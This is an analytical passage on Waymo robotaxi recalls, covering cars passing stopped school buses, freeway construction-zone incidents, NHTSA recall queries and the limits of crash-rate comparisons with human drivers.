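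The defect report links 12 citations to this behaviour. By late November, two school districts had counted 25 incidents, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA's Topka (2025) raised the Austin figure with Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Some of the 13 incidents beyond the 12 in the defect report may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. But Atlanta's count goes back to May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so the August release may not explain all of the Atlanta cases.

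### Recalling cars that never leave the company

An NHTSA investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which the regulator can demand documents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, what tests the company had run and what role remote staff played. A company that does not answer promptly and fully risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

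A manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a report describing the defect, the number of vehicles that have it and the remedy. In an ordinary recall, it then writes to the owners, some of whom never respond, and dealers repair the cars free of charge. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify, and it had updated all 3,067 vehicles three weeks before it filed recall 25E084 on 10 December. The filing changed nothing on the cars, but it put the defect on the public record and gave outsiders a date from which to judge the remedy.

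The recall report form suits physical parts better than software. Waymo entered the dates of two software releases under "production dates". It reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because every copy of a release contains the same error, whereas a bad batch of bolts may affect only some of the cars recalled.

If incidents continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy works. This check is especially important for a fleet that the manufacturer updates remotely, because every car has undoubtedly received the remedy and only its adequacy is in question.

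### Incidents after the fix

Waymo's chief safety officer said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin school district was not convinced and asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

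One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly in Austin on 12 January for a bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

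This could have happened even if the November fix had worked exactly as intended. Remote helpers can keep a robot working cheaply, but here the car depended on one to recognise a hazard, so the helper's mistakes became part of the system's failure rate.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), an entry in a private register of robot incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's reason for the query, that a majority of incidents occurred after the remedy date, but gives no count.

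The two districts' published figures do not show that majority. Austin reported five incidents in November 2025 and four more by late January. Even if all nine happened after 17 November, they would be less than a third of the 29 incidents in the two cities. NHTSA must therefore have counted later incidents, or incidents elsewhere.

### What the majority reveals about the fix

The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November. Schools were in session for roughly 35 weeks between that date and the opening of the query. If the fix had no effect, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If it had halved the number of incidents per school week, about two thirds still would have. A majority of incidents after the fix therefore rules out only a reduction of more than about three quarters in the weekly rate.

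Waymo's fleet also grew by almost half in that time, to 4,488 vehicles. That growth should matter less here because the query covers fewer vehicles than the original recall did. The miles each car drove near schools could still have changed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is fairly strong evidence of progress. Waymo received 12 citations in seven weeks in autumn 2025, and at that rate it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks since the end of March. Luck cannot explain the drop to zero, but less enforcement or different routes might.

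The same reply makes the November fix look less effective. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, all the incidents after the fix happened within about 15 school weeks. In that case, the fix reduced the weekly number of incidents by at most 40%, and later changes must have caused much of the decline. But the incidents may have continued without citations, since the first known case did not lead to one.

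EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time. The company has a point. Its cars keep receiving new releases, so a finding about the November 2025 remedy may no longer apply to the software on the road.

### Construction zones, twice

Waymo's freeway service had a similar history. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

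Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents until it had made operational changes, and restricted it again on 19 May. On 16 June, it began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the software by 29 June.

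*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites a later Waymo filing that lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from the first Phoenix incident to the last one in the Bay Area. These counts show no sign of a large improvement, but the comparison is rough because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and served a larger area by autumn.

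If no car entered a closed lane between 25 June and 1 October, the update would have looked successful for 14 weeks. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an observer with no prior view of its reliability could then have put the chance of another 14 weeks without an incident at only 50%.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. Human drivers make mistakes at road works too, but the robotaxis share the same software, so a single fault can cause many of them to make the same mistake.

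The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its corrections are effective.

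Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers closed freeway lanes and the other covers intersections where police direct traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the crash behind the second recall. On 8 May, a car stopped at an officer's signal, but after cross traffic hid the officer, it moved forward and collided with another vehicle. If this account is right, the software did not retain an instruction the car had obeyed, much as Uber's software in Tempe had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

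### New software or fewer roads

A manufacturer can respond to a defect by changing the software or by narrowing the operating domain. Waymo has done both. For example, after one of its cars entered a flooded road, Waymo restricted where its fleet could drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | New software | Narrower operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Installed 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo refused a restriction at school hours |
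| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Installed 16 to 29 June | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May until 25 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development on 30 November | No driverless freeway service since mid-November |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Installed mid-September to 6 November | None reported |

A restriction works immediately and needs no test of new weights, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone. However, it makes routes longer and loses the company fares, and the fault remains in the software. An update keeps the service running, but it may not fix the problem and can introduce a new one, as the August 2025 release did.

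Freeways are easy to exclude on a map, but school buses stop on ordinary streets. The Austin district therefore asked for a restriction by time of day, which would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours. This could have increased the risk by moving passengers to human-driven cars, which also pass school buses, but only if Waymo's updated cars were better than human drivers. Waymo claimed they were, but its defect report gives no figures to support that claim. Once incidents had continued after the fix, a temporary restriction would have been the more cautious choice.

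### Missing causes and tests

The cause field is blank in both the school-bus report and the June construction-zone report, so neither shows whether a learned component was at fault. Developers often train networks to predict what other road users will do and to recognise cones and signs, so learned components may well have contributed to both defects. But the rule that a car should avoid blocking a bus could be ordinary code.

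In the June report, Waymo attributes the incidents to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13 incidents were perception failures. The cause affects how much evidence a remedy needs, because retrained weights take more testing than a changed rule in ordinary code.

The reports include even less about testing. Waymo's school-bus report mentions only "successful validation" and omits the number of bus encounters, the pass mark and whether the tests included remote agents. The version of the June report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy as software improvements and operational protocols. In July, Waymo added a description of what the new software does but still did not explain how it had tested it. The later incidents could mean that the tests were too small, that they left out certain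 types of closure, or that the company accepted some remaining failures.

### A good average and a repeated mistake

Waymo also defends itself more broadly by citing its crash record. It claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

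To make such a comparison, an analyst divides the fleet's crashes by its miles driven and does the same for human drivers on similar roads. The fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. At the national rates behind the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries over that distance, so chance could not explain a 90% reduction in injuries. They would cause only about one death, so an analyst can learn very little about fatal crashes from the same mileage.

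The choice of human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt, because city streets differ from rural highways and police records omit many minor crashes. NPR's report doesn't give the mileage or the benchmark behind Waymo's percentages.

The public may see more accidents even when the crash rate is falling. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but its analysis of federal data showed that the crash rate per mile fell. For example, if mileage quadruples and the rate falls by a quarter, the number of accidents triples.

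The school-bus failures barely affect the fleet's average safety record. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks in which it received 12 citations. None of these incidents caused a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Even if one in a hundred such incidents had injured a child, they would have added less than one injury per 100 million miles. The overall record would still look excellent and would not show the risk to children getting off school buses.

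Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of school bus passing violations that Austin's school district reported in the same school year, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car. But human-driven cars vastly outnumber robotaxis. Comparing the two groups requires knowing how many stopped buses each encountered, which is why NHTSA asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered.
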